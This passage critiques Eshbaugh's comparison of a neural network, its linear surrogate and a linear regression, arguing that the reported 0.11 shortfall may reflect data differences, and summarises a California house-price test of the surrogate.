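The surrogate matched the network well but predicted costs worse than an ordinary linear regression. Eshbaugh concludes that the surrogate missed what made the network better than a linear model.

That explains why the surrogate did worse than the network, but not why it did worse than linear regression. If all three models were fitted and scored on the same data, the surrogate could fall short of the regression only to the extent that a linear function of the features could predict the network's errors. A shortfall of 0.11 would mean that a linear correction could remove about 85% of the network's squared error and raise its R² to 0.98. Either this network had an unusually large and simple bias, or part of the shortfall came from differences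 between the fitting and scoring data. The distinction between the two kinds of fit is sound, but the size of the shortfall may not be typical.

A test on California house prices supports the same point without this difficulty. Eshbaugh trained a network on districts in the middle 80% of the income range, then tested it and its linear surrogate on similar districts and on the richest 10%. The linearity score, which measures how closely the surrogate matches the network, was about 0.65 in both groups. The surrogate's root-mean-square error was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle group but 0.086 lower in the richest districts, where the network itself predicted prices poorly.
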